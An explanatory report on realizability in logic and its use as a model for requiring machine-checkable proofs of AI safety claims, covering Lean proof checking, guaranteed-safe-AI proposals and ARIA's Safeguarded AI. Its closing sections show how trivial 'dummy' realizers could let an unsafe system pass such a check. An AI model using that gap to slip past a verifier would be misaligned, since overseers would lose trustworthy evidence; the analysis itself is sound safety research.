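# Realizability as a model for demanding machine-checkable proofs of AI safety claims, and its limits

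## Background: claims, witnesses and checkers

Realizability is a family of interpretations in mathematical logic in which the truth value of a formula is the set of programs that witness it. A formula counts as true in this sense if at least one program witnesses it. The logician Stephen Kleene introduced the first such interpretation in 1945. A rule for judging the safety of artificial intelligence can have the same structure. Whoever claims that an AI system is safe, whether the developer or the system itself, must supply a proof or a program, which simple software then checks.

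This report compares realizability, an idea from logic, with several proposals from AI safety. The comparison is not an established evaluation method. Realizability in this sense is also unrelated to the "realizability assumption" of learning theory, which says that some rule available to the learner fits the data perfectly.

### Finding and checking

At a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in 1903, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 by hand on a blackboard, then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and got the same number. Finding those two factors had reportedly taken him years of Sundays. Anyone in the room who could multiply could check them in minutes, without knowing how he had found them or whether he was careful.

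The two factors are a certificate, a finite object that comes with a claim and lets a simple program check it. The checker is the program (here, long multiplication) that accepts or rejects the certificate. The hard part is finding the factors, but we don't have to trust the method that found them.

A much larger case came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge had worked with Anthropic's model Claude for months, according to press reports collected in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). He released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs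 that a computer can check, without an accompanying paper. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a version in ordinary prose would run to about 60,000 pages and that mathematicians cannot yet follow the argument.

They could check it, though. One day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified both the statement and the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker took 28 minutes to check the whole proof on 80 processor threads, and another took a little over three minutes on 64. The unpacked proof file is about 61 gigabytes, and the faster check needs some 50 gigabytes of memory. The checker can be a simple program even when the certificate is enormous. Mathematicians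 now know that the hypothesis is true, but the check doesn't explain why, and they will probably spend years working that out.

### Formal statements, formal proofs and kernels

A formal statement is a sentence in an artificial language whose fixed rules fully determine its meaning. For example, a library's rule that no book is on loan to two readers at once can be written as: for every book *b* and all readers *r* and *s*, if Loan(*b*, *r*) and Loan(*b*, *s*), then *r* = *s*. A formal statement can still be false, and a computer will process a false one as long as its grammar is correct.

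A specification is a formal statement that a program or system is required to satisfy. An obvious one for a lift is that the doors stay shut while the car is moving. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) give the example that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, which they consider quite easy to write as a specification.

A formal proof is also a finite object. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives a definition that goes back to David Hilbert. A proof is a sequence of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ, where each Aᵢ is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ. The last statement is the one proved. Suppose the library's axioms include "this book is on loan" and "if this book is on loan, it is not on the shelf". A three-line proof lists those two axioms and ends with "this book is not on the shelf". To check a proof,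 a program compares each line with the axioms and, if none matches, looks for two earlier lines that justify it. The program doesn't need to know what a book is, and the check is the same whether the lines came from a professor, a student or a machine that produces text by methods nobody understands.

Almost nobody writes proofs at that level of detail by hand. A proof assistant is software in which people, and lately AI systems, write proofs in a formal language and have the machine check them. Rocq is one example, and Lean, which dates from 2013, is the most popular among mathematicians. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) puts Lean's shared library, Mathlib, at over two million lines, enough to cover most of an undergraduate degree and a good part of graduate school. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) calls the problem that Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck",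 because no mathematician can personally verify every result their own work relies on.

Proof assistants are large programs, and large programs have bugs. Their designers therefore leave the final decision to a small part, the kernel, which only decides whether a finished proof is valid. Similarly, a chess arbiter who knows only how the pieces move can certify the record of a game between two grandmasters, either of whom would easily beat the arbiter. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that every proof in Lean has to pass the kernel. Lean's developers also recommend exporting the proof and running other people's checkers on it, in the hope that no two of them share a bug. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (de Moura, 2026) lists the small kernel and exportable proofs among Lean's basic features.

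### Claims that one example settles, and claims that no number of examples can

How much evidence a claim needs depends on its logical form. Three forms matter most here, and a vending machine can illustrate each of them.

A question is decidable when some program always finishes and gives the right answer, yes or no. "Does this particular sequence of button presses produce a drink without payment?" is decidable, assuming that the machine responds to each press within a fixed time, because a program can press the buttons and check the result.

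"Some sequence of presses produces a free drink" is a Σ1 claim, meaning a claim that some object passes a decidable test, written ∃*x* T(*x*), where T is the test. One working sequence proves it, and anybody can repeat the demonstration. A person who has found none so far has learned little, since sequences can be arbitrarily long and the next one may work.

"No sequence of presses produces a free drink" is a Π1 claim, meaning a claim that every object passes a decidable test, or ∀*x* T(*x*). A single free drink would refute it, but ten thousand correct transactions would not prove it. Fermat's Last Theorem has this form. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, contains a false version of the theorem, which states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero,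 so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 and *n* = 3 is a counterexample. The theorem holds for positive numbers, but no table of failed attempts to find a solution could have proved it. The Riemann hypothesis is also equivalent to a Π1 claim, and it remained a conjecture even though computers had confirmed before 2026 that trillions of zeros lie on the critical line.

A proof gets around this because it is a finite text about infinitely many cases, and an algorithm can decide whether a given text is a valid proof of a given statement. So "this claim has a proof" is Σ1 even when the claim is Π1, and anyone who finds a proof can show that one exists by handing it over. However, Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent formal system with a checkable list of axioms and enough arithmetic can prove every true Π1 claim.

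### Statements as constructions, proofs as programs

In classical logic, a statement is true or false whether or not anyone can tell which. In the first decades of the twentieth century, L. E. J. Brouwer, Arend Heyting and Andrey Kolmogorov developed a stricter reading, in which a person may assert a statement only if they have a construction for it. Kolmogorov described the statement as a problem and the construction as its solution. What counts as a construction depends on the statement's logical form.

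| Statement | A construction for it |
|---|---|
| A and B | a construction for A together with one for B |
| A or B | a construction for one of the two, with a label that tells which |
| if A, then B | a method that turns any construction for A into one for B |
| there is an *x* with A(*x*) | a particular *x*, together with a construction for A(*x*) |
| for every *x*, A(*x*) | a method that takes any *x* and returns a construction for A(*x*) |
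| not A | a method that would turn any construction for A into one for an absurdity such as 0 = 1, which has none |

The two readings differ most visibly in the row for "or". "Either this chatbot refuses every request for a bomb recipe, or there is a request that gets one out of it" is trivially true in classical logic, which accepts "A or not A" for any A. On the constructive reading, asserting it requires either a method that establishes refusal for every request or an actual request that succeeds. A strict safety evaluator would want roughly this standard. The three founders did not define exactly what a "method" is, and different schools have defined it differently. Kleene defined it as a computer program.

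Haskell Curry noticed in 1934, and William Howard worked out more fully in 1969, that certain systems of logic and certain programming languages have the same rules under different names. A formula corresponds to a type, which describes what a program takes in and gives back, and a proof of the formula corresponds to a program of that type. For example, the proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is the program that takes a pair and returns it in the opposite order. Checking a proof then becomes type-checking, the routine many programming languages use to reject code that passes a word to a function that takes a number. Proof languages restrict the kinds of loop they allow, because a program that runs forever could otherwise pass for a proof of anything.

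Lean is based on this correspondence, but mathematicians who use Lean also use non-constructive methods. Sutherland's audit of the Riemann proof lists three axioms that the proof depends on, all standard. One is a form of the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain objects exist without giving a way to compute them. A kernel can check such a proof in full, but nobody can run all of it as a program, so a valid certificate does not always provide a working witness program.

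### Why people ask this of AI

Developers do not fully understand how large AI models arrive at their outputs, and an evaluator may have reason to distrust those outputs. The evaluator can still use them when checking an answer is easier than finding it. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people can require even an inscrutable system to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. The proof's validity does not depend on the system's aims, and checking it takes little computation. They compare this to drug approval, except that enforcement would be automatic because computer hardware would not run any code that came without a proof. People would keep control of the specification, and AI would help them make it complete.

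*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) named this family of approaches and set out its three components: a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that supplies the guarantee. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes "guaranteed safety by design" among its research areas.

The British research agency ARIA has put £59 million behind the idea. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, programme director Ammann writes that AI does the hard work of search while the checker "stays small and trusted". The more ambitious original plan of 2024 aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper". Ammann now considers timely international agreement on that less likely, and the programme has turned to building tools and to cybersecurity. According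 to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, £22 million goes to eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for real software and hardware. In this programme, at least, proof has become more of an engineering goal for particular systems and less of a condition for using AI in general.

A lack of proofs is no longer the obvious objection to demanding machine-checkable ones. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro conceded that AI did not yet have all the abilities their plan required. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by one of its models, and according to Xena, about 45% came with some Lean code. Ordinary researchers can also use AI to write Lean. Taylor, a mathematician with little programming experience, attended roughly ten hours of Lean classes in late 2025 and by the following spring had two joint papers in Lean, with AI writing the code.

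There is no agreed formal statement of "this system is safe", whereas mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says even though no one has proved it. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them as proof search grows, which people will still have to read for themselves.

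## How realizability turns a claim into a set of programs

Kleene's *On the interpretation of intuitionistic number theory* (1945) turned the methods of the constructive reading into programs. It starts from the claim that there is a number with some property P. For a constructivist, Kleene writes, this is an "incomplete communication". It leaves out the number, or a method for obtaining it, and whatever else is needed to see that the number has P. A realizer is a program or piece of data that supplies this missing information. If a developer tells an evaluator that there is a way to shut a system down, a realizer of that claim contains the shutdown method.

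### Programs as numbers

Kleene's formulas are about the natural numbers, and his realizers are natural numbers too, so pairs and programs must be coded as numbers. In *Notes on realizability*, Bauer (2024) codes the pair ⟨*m*, *n*⟩ as 2ᵐ(2*n* + 1). For example, ⟨2, 0⟩ becomes 4 and ⟨1, 2⟩ becomes 10. Every natural number except 0 is the code of exactly one pair, and a short program can recover *m* and *n* from the code.

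A computer stores a program's text as a string of zeros and ones, which can be read as a number in binary. Every number is also the code of some program, because Bauer assigns one fixed trivial program to all the numbers that don't decode to a valid program. The notation *e*(*n*) denotes the output of program number *e* on input *n*, and it is undefined if the program runs forever.

### Kleene's clauses

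The definition works from simple formulas up to complex ones, with one clause for each logical form:

- Any number realizes the equation *s* = *t* if the equation is true, and no number does if it is false.
- ⟨*a*, *b*⟩ realizes "A and B" if *a* realizes A and *b* realizes B.
- ⟨*i*, *b*⟩ realizes "A or B" if *i* is 0 and *b* realizes A, or *i* is 1 and *b* realizes B.
- *e* realizes "if A, then B" if, for every *a* that realizes A, *e*(*a*) is defined and realizes B.
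- *e* realizes "for every *x*, A(*x*)" if, for every number *n*, *e*(*n*) is defined and realizes A(*n*).
- ⟨*n*, *b*⟩ realizes "there is an *x* with A(*x*)" if *b* realizes A(*n*).
- Any number realizes "not A" if no number realizes A.

These clauses are the rows of the earlier table of constructions, with programs in place of methods. Authors differ over the first clause. Miquel (2021), in *An introduction to Kleene realizability*, accepts only 0 as a realizer of a true equation. Troelstra, in *Realizability*, starts from the version above and points out that such small variations don't matter, because a program can convert the realizers of one version into those of the other.

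A realizer of "if A, then B" has to work on every realizer of A, and there may be infinitely many of them. On any other input it can do anything, including run forever. So a program that realizes "if the sensor reading is genuine, then the valve stays shut" guarantees nothing if someone has tampered with the sensor. Either every number realizes "not A" or none does, so a realizer of a negated claim carries no information.

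### A worked example: every request has a permitted action

Consider a program that manages someone's files. It receives requests as numbers, and the remainder on division by 3 gives the kind of request. The program can carry out the request (action 0), ask the owner first (action 1) or refuse (action 2). The policy is as follows.

| Requests | Kind | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 6, … | read a file | carry out (0), ask (1) |
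| 1, 4, 7, … | delete a file | ask (1), refuse (2) |
| 2, 5, 8, … | delete the backup | refuse (2) |

Let *p*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if the policy permits action *y* for request *x*, and 0 otherwise. The claim "for every request there is a permitted action" is then the formula ∀*x* ∃*y* *p*(*x*, *y*) = 1.

We find the claim's realizers by applying the clauses from the outside in. The clause for "for every" requires a realizer to be a program *e* that gives an output on every request *x*. The clause for "there is" requires that output to be a pair ⟨*y*, *b*⟩ in which *b* realizes *p*(*x*, *y*) = 1. The clause for equations allows *b* to be any number, as long as the equation is true. So a realizer is a program that takes any request and returns a permitted action along with an arbitrary number.

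One such program divides *x* by 3, takes the remainder *r* and returns ⟨*r*, 0⟩, which is the number 2ʳ. On request 5 it returns 4, the code of ⟨2, 0⟩, and refuses to delete the backup. Another realizer tries actions 0, 1, 2 in turn and returns the first one that the policy permits. The two programs give the same answer to every request, but they are different texts and so different numbers.

A realizer must halt with a correct output on every request. The program that always asks the owner is not a realizer, because it always returns ⟨1, 0⟩, which is correct for requests 0 and 1 but wrong for request 2, where the policy forbids even the owner from deleting the backup. A program that handles the first billion requests correctly and then runs forever on the next one is not a realizer either. The definition doesn't include a method for recognizing realizers, and no algorithm can decide for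 every program whether it is one.

### The truth value as a set

The truth value of a formula A is the set of all its realizers, {*n* : *n* realizes A}. In *The Effective Topos* (1982), Hyland credits the logician Dana Scott with first noticing that one can treat these sets as truth values. Each logical connective then becomes an operation on sets of numbers. The truth value of "A and B" contains every pair with one member from each set. The truth value of "A or B" contains the members of both sets, each labeled to show which set it came from. A false equation gets the empty set, and a true one gets the set of all numbers.

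In the example, the pairs ⟨2, *b*⟩, for any *b*, realize the claim "there is a permitted action for request 5". Their codes are 4, 12, 20 and so on, the odd multiples of 4. For request 3, a request to read a file, the pairs ⟨0, *b*⟩ and ⟨1, *b*⟩ realize the corresponding claim. Their codes are the odd numbers and the odd multiples of 2, together all the numbers not divisible by 4. Both claims are true, but their truth values have no member in common because no action is permitted for both requests.

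The truth value of the whole formula contains the code of every program that answers all requests correctly in the required format, regardless of how the program is written or how fast it runs.

### From a proof to a program

So far the realizers have come from writing a program and seeing that it works, but they can also come from proofs. Heyting arithmetic is the standard formal system for constructive reasoning about numbers. It has the usual axioms of arithmetic, including induction, but its logic leaves out the rule that A or not A holds for every A. The soundness theorem, which goes back to Kleene, is that if Heyting arithmetic proves A, then some number realizes A.

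The proof of the theorem is a recipe for building the realizer. Miquel translates a formal proof into a program one inference at a time, roughly like this:

| Step in the proof | Piece of program |
|---|---|
| assume A, derive B, conclude "if A, then B" | a program that takes a realizer of A as its input |
| from "if A, then B" and A, conclude B | run the first program on the second |
| from A, conclude "A or B" | attach the label 0 |
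| argue by cases from "A or B" | read the label and branch |
| give an example for "there is an *x*" | pair the example with the realizer of its property |
| induction | a loop that starts at 0 and counts up |

For the last row, suppose *a* realizes A(0) and *f* realizes "for every *x*, if A(*x*), then A(*x* + 1)". Given a number *n*, the program starts with *a*. It applies *f*(0) to *a* to get a realizer of A(1), applies *f*(1) to that to get a realizer of A(2), and continues until it has a realizer of A(*n*).

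A constructive proof that every request has a permitted action might first show by induction that every number leaves remainder 0, 1 or 2 on division by 3. The number 0 leaves remainder 0, and each next number moves the remainder one place along the cycle. The proof would then name an action for each of the three cases. The program extracted from this proof handles request 5 by counting 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, reading off the final remainder and refusing. It is slower than dividing by 3, but nobody had to write it separately. A different proof could name "ask the owner" for read requests, which would give a program that asks more often. The formula allows either program, so which permitted action a user gets depends on the proof.

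Miquel shows that, in general, a proof of "for every *x* there is a *y* with A(*x*, *y*)" yields a program φ that always stops, and that Heyting arithmetic proves A(*n*, φ(*n*)) for each number *n*. Troelstra gives a strong form of the soundness theorem for all closed formulas, which have no free variables. If Heyting arithmetic proves such a formula A, it also proves "*n* realizes A" for a particular number *n*. So a proof of the claim provides both a program and a proof that the program realizes the claim.

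Many ordinary proofs don't allow this. One of Miquel's examples is the theorem that at least one of the numbers e + π and eπ is transcendental, meaning that it is not a root of any polynomial with integer coefficients. If neither were transcendental, then e and π, the two roots of *X*² − (e + π)*X* + eπ, would not be either, but mathematicians proved in the nineteenth century that both are. The argument is correct, but it contains no label to identify which of e + π and eπ is transcendental.

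Kleene also refined the interpretation so that a compound claim has a realizer only if the claim is also provable. This version can be used to show that whenever Heyting arithmetic proves a closed formula "A or B", it proves A or it proves B, and whenever it proves that there is an *x* with A(*x*), it proves A(*n*) for some particular *n*. Classical arithmetic has neither property. For example, it proves "G or not G" for Gödel's undecidable sentence G, but it proves neither G nor "not G".

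Some formulas have realizers but no proof, so the converse of soundness fails. G is one example, because it is a true Π1 claim, and a program that returns 0 on every input realizes any true claim that all numbers satisfy some equation. Another is Church's thesis, the principle that whenever every *x* has a *y* with A(*x*, *y*), some program computes such a *y* from *x*. It has a realizer, more or less because it is built into the definition of realizability, but Heyting arithmetic does not prove it and classical arithmetic refutes it. Troelstra shows that the formulas Heyting arithmetic can prove to be realized are exactly the theorems of Heyting arithmetic with a single generalized form of Church's thesis added.

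### Why "safe or not safe" has no realizer

Say that a program is safe if it never opens a certain valve. Let *b*(*x*, *k*) be 1 if program number *x* opens the valve within its first *k* steps, and 0 otherwise. Safe(*x*) is then the formula ∀*k* *b*(*x*, *k*) = 0. Consider the claim that every program is safe or not safe:

∀*x* (Safe(*x*) or not Safe(*x*)).

This is trivial in classical logic, but under Kleene's clauses it would need a realizer, a program *t* that takes any *x* and returns a pair whose first part is 0 or 1.

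The label would always be right. If it is 0, then Safe(*x*) has a realizer, so *b*(*x*, *k*) = 0 for every *k* and the program is safe. If it is 1, then Safe(*x*) has no realizer. But if *x* were safe, the program that returns 0 on every input would realize Safe(*x*), so *x* is not safe. Anyone with *t* could therefore tell whether an arbitrary program is safe by running *t* and checking the label.

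But such a person could also solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. They could wrap any program *x* in a new program *x*′ that simulates *x* without giving it access to the valve, and opens the valve if the simulation ends. Then *x*′ is safe exactly when *x* runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program solves the halting problem. If one did, somebody could write a program that runs the solver on itself and does the opposite of what it predicts. Hence *t* doesn't exist. Miquel and Troelstra both give this argument for halting itself, without the valve. Since *t* doesn't exist, the soundness theorem also implies that Heyting arithmetic cannot prove the claim.

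By the clause for "not", every number realizes the negation, "it is not the case that every program is safe or not safe", which is classically false. So an evaluator can't assume that a realized claim is classically true. Realizability and classical truth do agree for claims with the form of the file example, where a decidable test follows "for every *x* there is a *y*". A realizer finds a *y* that passes the test for each *x*, so the claim is true. Conversely, if the claim is true, a program that tries every *y* in turn will realize it. For more complicated formulas, realizability and classical truth can disagree.

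The realized negation means that no single program can compute, from each program's number, a realizer of "this program is safe or not safe". It doesn't mean that some program is neither safe nor unsafe, and no such program exists on either reading. For example, if program 4,711 is safe, then ⟨0, *c*⟩ realizes "4,711 is safe or not safe", where *c* is the code of the program that always returns 0. If it isn't safe, ⟨1, 0⟩ does. We may have no idea which case holds. Miquel adds that an intuitionist would reject even this argument, because it assumes that Safe(4,711) either has a realizer or doesn't.

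### Ordering truth values by programs

Hyland's effective topos makes this difference between one case and all cases precise. A topos is, roughly, a universe of mathematical objects with its own logic. In the effective topos, the truth values are sets of natural numbers, and a set U lies below a set V if a single program turns every member of U into a member of V. Such a program is a realizer of "if U, then V".

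For single sets, the order distinguishes only two truth values, "has a realizer" and "has none". If V has a member *v*, then the program that ignores its input and returns *v* puts every U below V, so any two non-empty sets lie below each other and are equivalent. For example, "there is a permitted action for request 5" is equivalent to 0 = 0, even though the realizers of the first are 4, 12, 20 and so on, while every number realizes the second.

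Learning only that a closed formula has a realizer gives an evaluator one bit of information. "There is a procedure that shuts the system down" may well have a non-empty truth value, but knowing this isn't enough to shut the system down. The evaluator needs a particular realizer in that set, because the realizer contains the procedure.

The order also applies to claims that depend on a variable. Let Vₓ be the truth value of "there is a permitted action for request *x*". To compare families of sets like this one, Hyland requires one program that works for every *x* without receiving *x* as an input. None of the sets Vₓ is empty, so each taken alone is equivalent to "true". The whole family is not, because one program would have to turn any number into a member of every Vₓ. Its output on input 0 would have to be both a number that 4 does not divide, for request 3, and a multiple of 4, for request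 5, which is impossible.

The obstacle disappears if we replace the family that is constantly "true" with the family of sets {*x*}, each of which has the request number as its only member. The program then receives *x*, computes the remainder and returns 2ʳ. The natural numbers of the effective topos work this way, since the only realizer of "*n* is a natural number" is *n* itself. Hyland proves that a sentence of Heyting arithmetic is true of these natural numbers exactly when it is realized in Kleene's sense.

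Each instance of "program *x* is safe or not safe" has a realizer, but no single program can take *x* as input and find the realizer for every *x*.

### Realizers with types

Kleene's realizers are numbers, and any number can be run as a program on any other. In 1959 Georg Kreisel introduced modified realizability, in which the realizers are programs in a typed language. A formula first determines the type its realizers must have. *Syntactic Effectful Realizability in Higher-Order Logic* (Cohen, Grunfeld and colleagues, 2025) follows Kreisel and translates each proposition into a type and a specification that picks out the realizers among the programs of that type.

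In the file example, the type is functions from numbers to numbers. The typed version drops the padding because the realizer of an equation carries no information. The specification is that *p*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) = 1 for every *x*. The program that always asks the owner has the right type but fails the specification. A type-checker will catch a program that returns text instead of an action, but not one that returns the wrong action.

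Every program in the typed language of Kreisel's version stops, and this changes which formulas have realizers. One case of Markov's principle is that if program *x* cannot keep the valve shut forever, then it opens the valve by some step. In Kleene's sense, this has a realizer, a program that runs *x* until the valve opens. If the valve never opens, the realizer never stops, but then the premise has no realizer and the clause for "if, then" is satisfied automatically.

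A typed realizer can't wait like that. It must always return a step number *k*, which must be right whenever the valve opens. Anyone could then decide whether a given program is safe by computing *k* and checking whether the valve has opened by step *k*, because if it hasn't, it never will. No program can decide this in every case, so Markov's principle has no typed realizer. Logicians use the difference to show that Heyting arithmetic cannot prove the principle.

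### Realizers that pass every test

Kleene's interpretation realizes some classically false sentences, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use ordinary mathematics. From the 1990s on, Jean-Louis Krivine developed a version that agrees with classical logic. It defines a formula by the possible attempts to refute it, which Barbarossa's *From Formulas to Programs, Part 2* (2025) calls counterwitnesses. These can be thought of as tests, and the truth value of the formula is the set of programs that pass all of them.

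More exactly, a test is a stack of programs that the program under test can use as inputs. A program paired with a stack forms a process, which runs step by step. One first chooses which processes count as successful, with the condition that any process leading to a successful one is also successful. A test of "if A, then B" consists of a program that passes all the tests of A, followed by a test of B. The tests of "for every *x*, A(*x*)" are all the tests of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on. This resembles red-teaming, where testers try to make a system misbehave, except that a realizer must pass every test the definition allows, usually infinitely many.

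The programming language has one special instruction, callcc, short for "call with current continuation". It saves the current stack and lets the program return to it later. Timothy Griffin noticed in 1990 that callcc's type is a law of classical logic, ((A → B) → A) → A, from which "A or not A" follows for every A.

With callcc, a program can realize "program *x* opens the valve at some step, or it never does" without solving the halting problem. It saves the stack and returns "never". To refute that answer, a tester has to produce a step *k* at which the valve opens. If the tester does, the program restores the saved stack and returns "it opens, at step *k*" instead. No test can refute the new answer, because the tester has supplied the evidence for it. A realizer in this sense can pass every test of a disjunction without first determining which side is true. An evaluator who wants to know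 whether the valve will open learns little from it, since the first answer is always "never".

When the claim is only that some number passes a decidable test, the backtracking does end with a correct example. So a classical proof that every request has a permitted action still yields a program that finds one for each request.

Saved stacks also make cheating possible. A stack that tests A can serve as a program that passes the tests of "not A", and almost every formula has some test. Barbarossa explains that a realizer must therefore be "proof-like", meaning that its text contains no ready-made saved stack, although it may save stacks while it runs. It must also pass its tests whichever processes one has chosen to count as successful. Under these rules Krivine found realizers for the axioms of standard set theory, which go far beyond arithmetic.

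### Realizers with side effects

Most programs in use do more than turn inputs into outputs. They also have effects, such as keeping records, making random choices and breaking off when something goes wrong. Realizers of Kleene's kind have only one effect, which is that they may never stop. Their usual abstract setting is a partial combinatory algebra, a collection of objects that can be applied to each other, with enough basic operations to express every program. *From Partial to Monadic* (2025) generalizes these algebras so that applying one object to another can also involve non-determinism, stored state or jumps like those of callcc. The generalized algebras support realizability in the same way as the old ones.

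Cohen and colleagues do something similar for typed realizers. They leave the choice of effects open and prove the soundness theorem once, for every choice, with a proof checked in Rocq. If the effect is the ability to save and restore stacks, they recover Krivine's classical realizability.

Effects can also change which principles hold. One example they discuss is countable choice, which says that if every number *n* has some suitable *y*, then there is a function that assigns a suitable *y* to each *n*. This principle is easy to realize with deterministic realizers, because the realizer of the premise is already such a function. But suppose the program that manages the files chooses at random, for each read request, whether to carry it out or ask the owner first. Both actions are permitted, so on a reading that requires every possible outcome to be correct, the program still realizes "for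 every request there is a permitted action". However, it may respond differently to the same request on different occasions, so it doesn't define a function from requests to actions. A language model that samples its replies behaves the same way.

The remedy is memoization, in which the program stores its first answer to each request and repeats it whenever the request recurs. According to Cohen and colleagues, this is enough to realize countable choice, and it still works alongside other effects as long as the program's memory follows the usual rules for storage and lookup.

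## Why a witness program needs a proof attached

A developer could answer an evaluator's demand for evidence by handing over a program as a realizer of the claim that the system is safe. The evaluator would then have to check whether the program is a realizer. Kleene's clauses define what this means, but for most claims they don't provide a way to check it. Worse, anyone could write the realizer for a typical safety claim without looking at the system.

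### How hard it is to check a realizer

A realizer is easy to check when the claim is that some input passes a decidable test. An example is the claim "some input makes the system print its password", assuming the system always responds within a fixed time. The realizer contains the input, so the evaluator runs the system on it and looks at the output.

Checking a candidate is much harder for "every request has a permitted action", the claim about the program that manages files. A candidate *e* is a realizer if for every request *x* there is a number *k* such that *e* stops on *x* within *k* steps and returns a permitted action. This is a Π2 claim, meaning it has the form ∀*x* ∃*k* T(*x*, *k*) for a decidable test T. Running *e* can never confirm that it is a realizer. It can show that *e* is not one if *e* returns a forbidden action for some request, but if *e* has been running on request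 5 for a week, the evaluator can't tell whether it is slow or will never stop.

Checking whether a program is a realizer can be hard even when the claim itself is easy to confirm, as this one is from the policy table. Take any program *f* and build a candidate that first runs *f* on the request and then, if *f* stops, returns the correct answer. This candidate is a realizer exactly when *f* stops on every input, and finding out whether a program stops on every input is as hard as any Π2 question.

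Barenbaum (2026), in *Verifiers and Generators*, points out that Kleene's clause for "and" also gives a checking procedure, since one can check a pair by checking its two parts. The clause for "if, then" gives no such procedure. Consider "if every request has a permitted action, then some *y* passes a further test". To check a realizer of this, the evaluator has to consider every program that might realize the premise, and whether a given program does so is already a Π2 question. In full, the condition has the form "for every … there is … for every …", so it is a Π3 claim. Using this implication as the premise of another adds a fourth quantifier, and so on.

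### Typing and realizing

A type-checker always accepts or rejects a program, because its answer depends only on the program's text and not on what happens when the program runs. Dagand, Rieg and Scherer (2019), in *Functional Pearl*, contrast this with realizability, which they call "wildly undecidable". Their example is the program "if false then true else 42". It always returns 42, so it behaves as a number and realizes the type of numbers. A type-checker rejects it because one branch is a truth value and the other is a number.

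A program's behavior is also harder to judge because it depends on the input. A program that takes an input and runs it on itself is harmless on its own, but it never stops when given itself as input. Realizability therefore classifies a function by what it does with every permitted input, while a simple type system excludes this program from the start because no type fits it.

Type systems of this kind reject some good programs, but they come with a theorem, which Dagand and colleagues call the adequacy lemma, that every well-typed program is a realizer of its type. How useful this guarantee is depends on the type. The type of functions from numbers to numbers includes file managers that return forbidden actions, but in Lean or Rocq a programmer can write a type whose members return an action together with a proof that the policy permits it. Type-checking then shows that the program returns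 only permitted actions, but only because somebody has put the proof into the program's text.

### Realizers that anyone could write

For a large class of claims, the realizer contains nothing worth checking. A Harrop formula is a formula with no "or" or "there exists" except in the premises of implications. Miquel (2021), in *Kleene realizability and negative translations*, assigns each such formula a dummy program, which depends only on how the formula is put together:

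| Harrop formula | Dummy program |
|---|---|
| an equation | 0 |
| H₁ and H₂ | the pair of their dummies |
| if A, then H | ignore the input and return the dummy of H |
| for every *x*, H(*x*) | ignore the input and return the dummy of H |

If a closed Harrop formula has any realizer at all, its dummy is one.

Miquel's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that for all *x*, *y*, *z* and *n*, if *n* > 2, then *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ ≠ *z*ⁿ. The dummy realizer takes six inputs (the four numbers, a realizer of *n* > 2 and a realizer of the equation that the theorem rules out), ignores them all and returns 0. Andrew Wiles needed years to prove the theorem, but its realizer fits on one line. This is useful to programmers, who can extract a program from a proof that uses the theorem as a lemma and insert the dummy wherever the lemma occurs, without having a proof of the lemma.

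Taken literally, though, Miquel's formula is false. It lets *x*, *y* and *z* all be 0, as in the false version in Xena's post, so no program realizes it, including its dummy. Replacing *x*, *y* and *z* with *x* + 1, *y* + 1 and *z* + 1 gives the true theorem. The corrected formula has exactly the same dummy, so nobody could tell from the program which formula it came with.

"No input ever causes a violation" has the same problem. Let *v*(*x*) be 1 if input *x* causes a violation and 0 otherwise. The claim is then ∀*x* *v*(*x*) = 0, a Harrop formula whose dummy returns 0 on every input. This constant program is a realizer if the system is safe, and otherwise the claim has no realizer. The developers of a safe system and a dangerous one can therefore submit the same program, and the evaluator can't tell whether it is a realizer without finding out whether the system is safe. By contrast, if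 an attacker claims that some input does cause a violation, the attacker's realizer contains that input.

The problem also affects formulas that aren't Harrop formulas. Vos and de Boer, in *Handout Week 6, Models of Intuitionism*, consider formulas that may also contain "there is an *x*" directly in front of an equation, such as "Every request has a permitted action". If such a formula is true, it too has a realizer that one can read off from its syntax, a program that tries every possible answer in turn. Unlike a constant program, this one is useful when the claim is true. But the developer can write it without knowing whether the claim is true, and if it isn't, the program will search forever on some request.

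The evaluator also gains nothing by demanding a second realizer, this time of the statement "program *e* is a realizer of A". According to the handout, every statement of this form is equivalent to a formula of the kind just described. So if the statement is true, anyone can write down a realizer for it from its syntax.

Rewording a claim can also remove the information from its realizers. The Gödel–Gentzen translation replaces "A or B" with "it is not the case that A and B both fail", and "there is an *x* with A(*x*)" with "it is not the case that A(*x*) fails for every *x*". Classical logic treats the new wording as equivalent. A realizer of "some procedure shuts the system down" contains the procedure. But if "it is not the case that every procedure fails to shut the system down" is true, any number realizes it.

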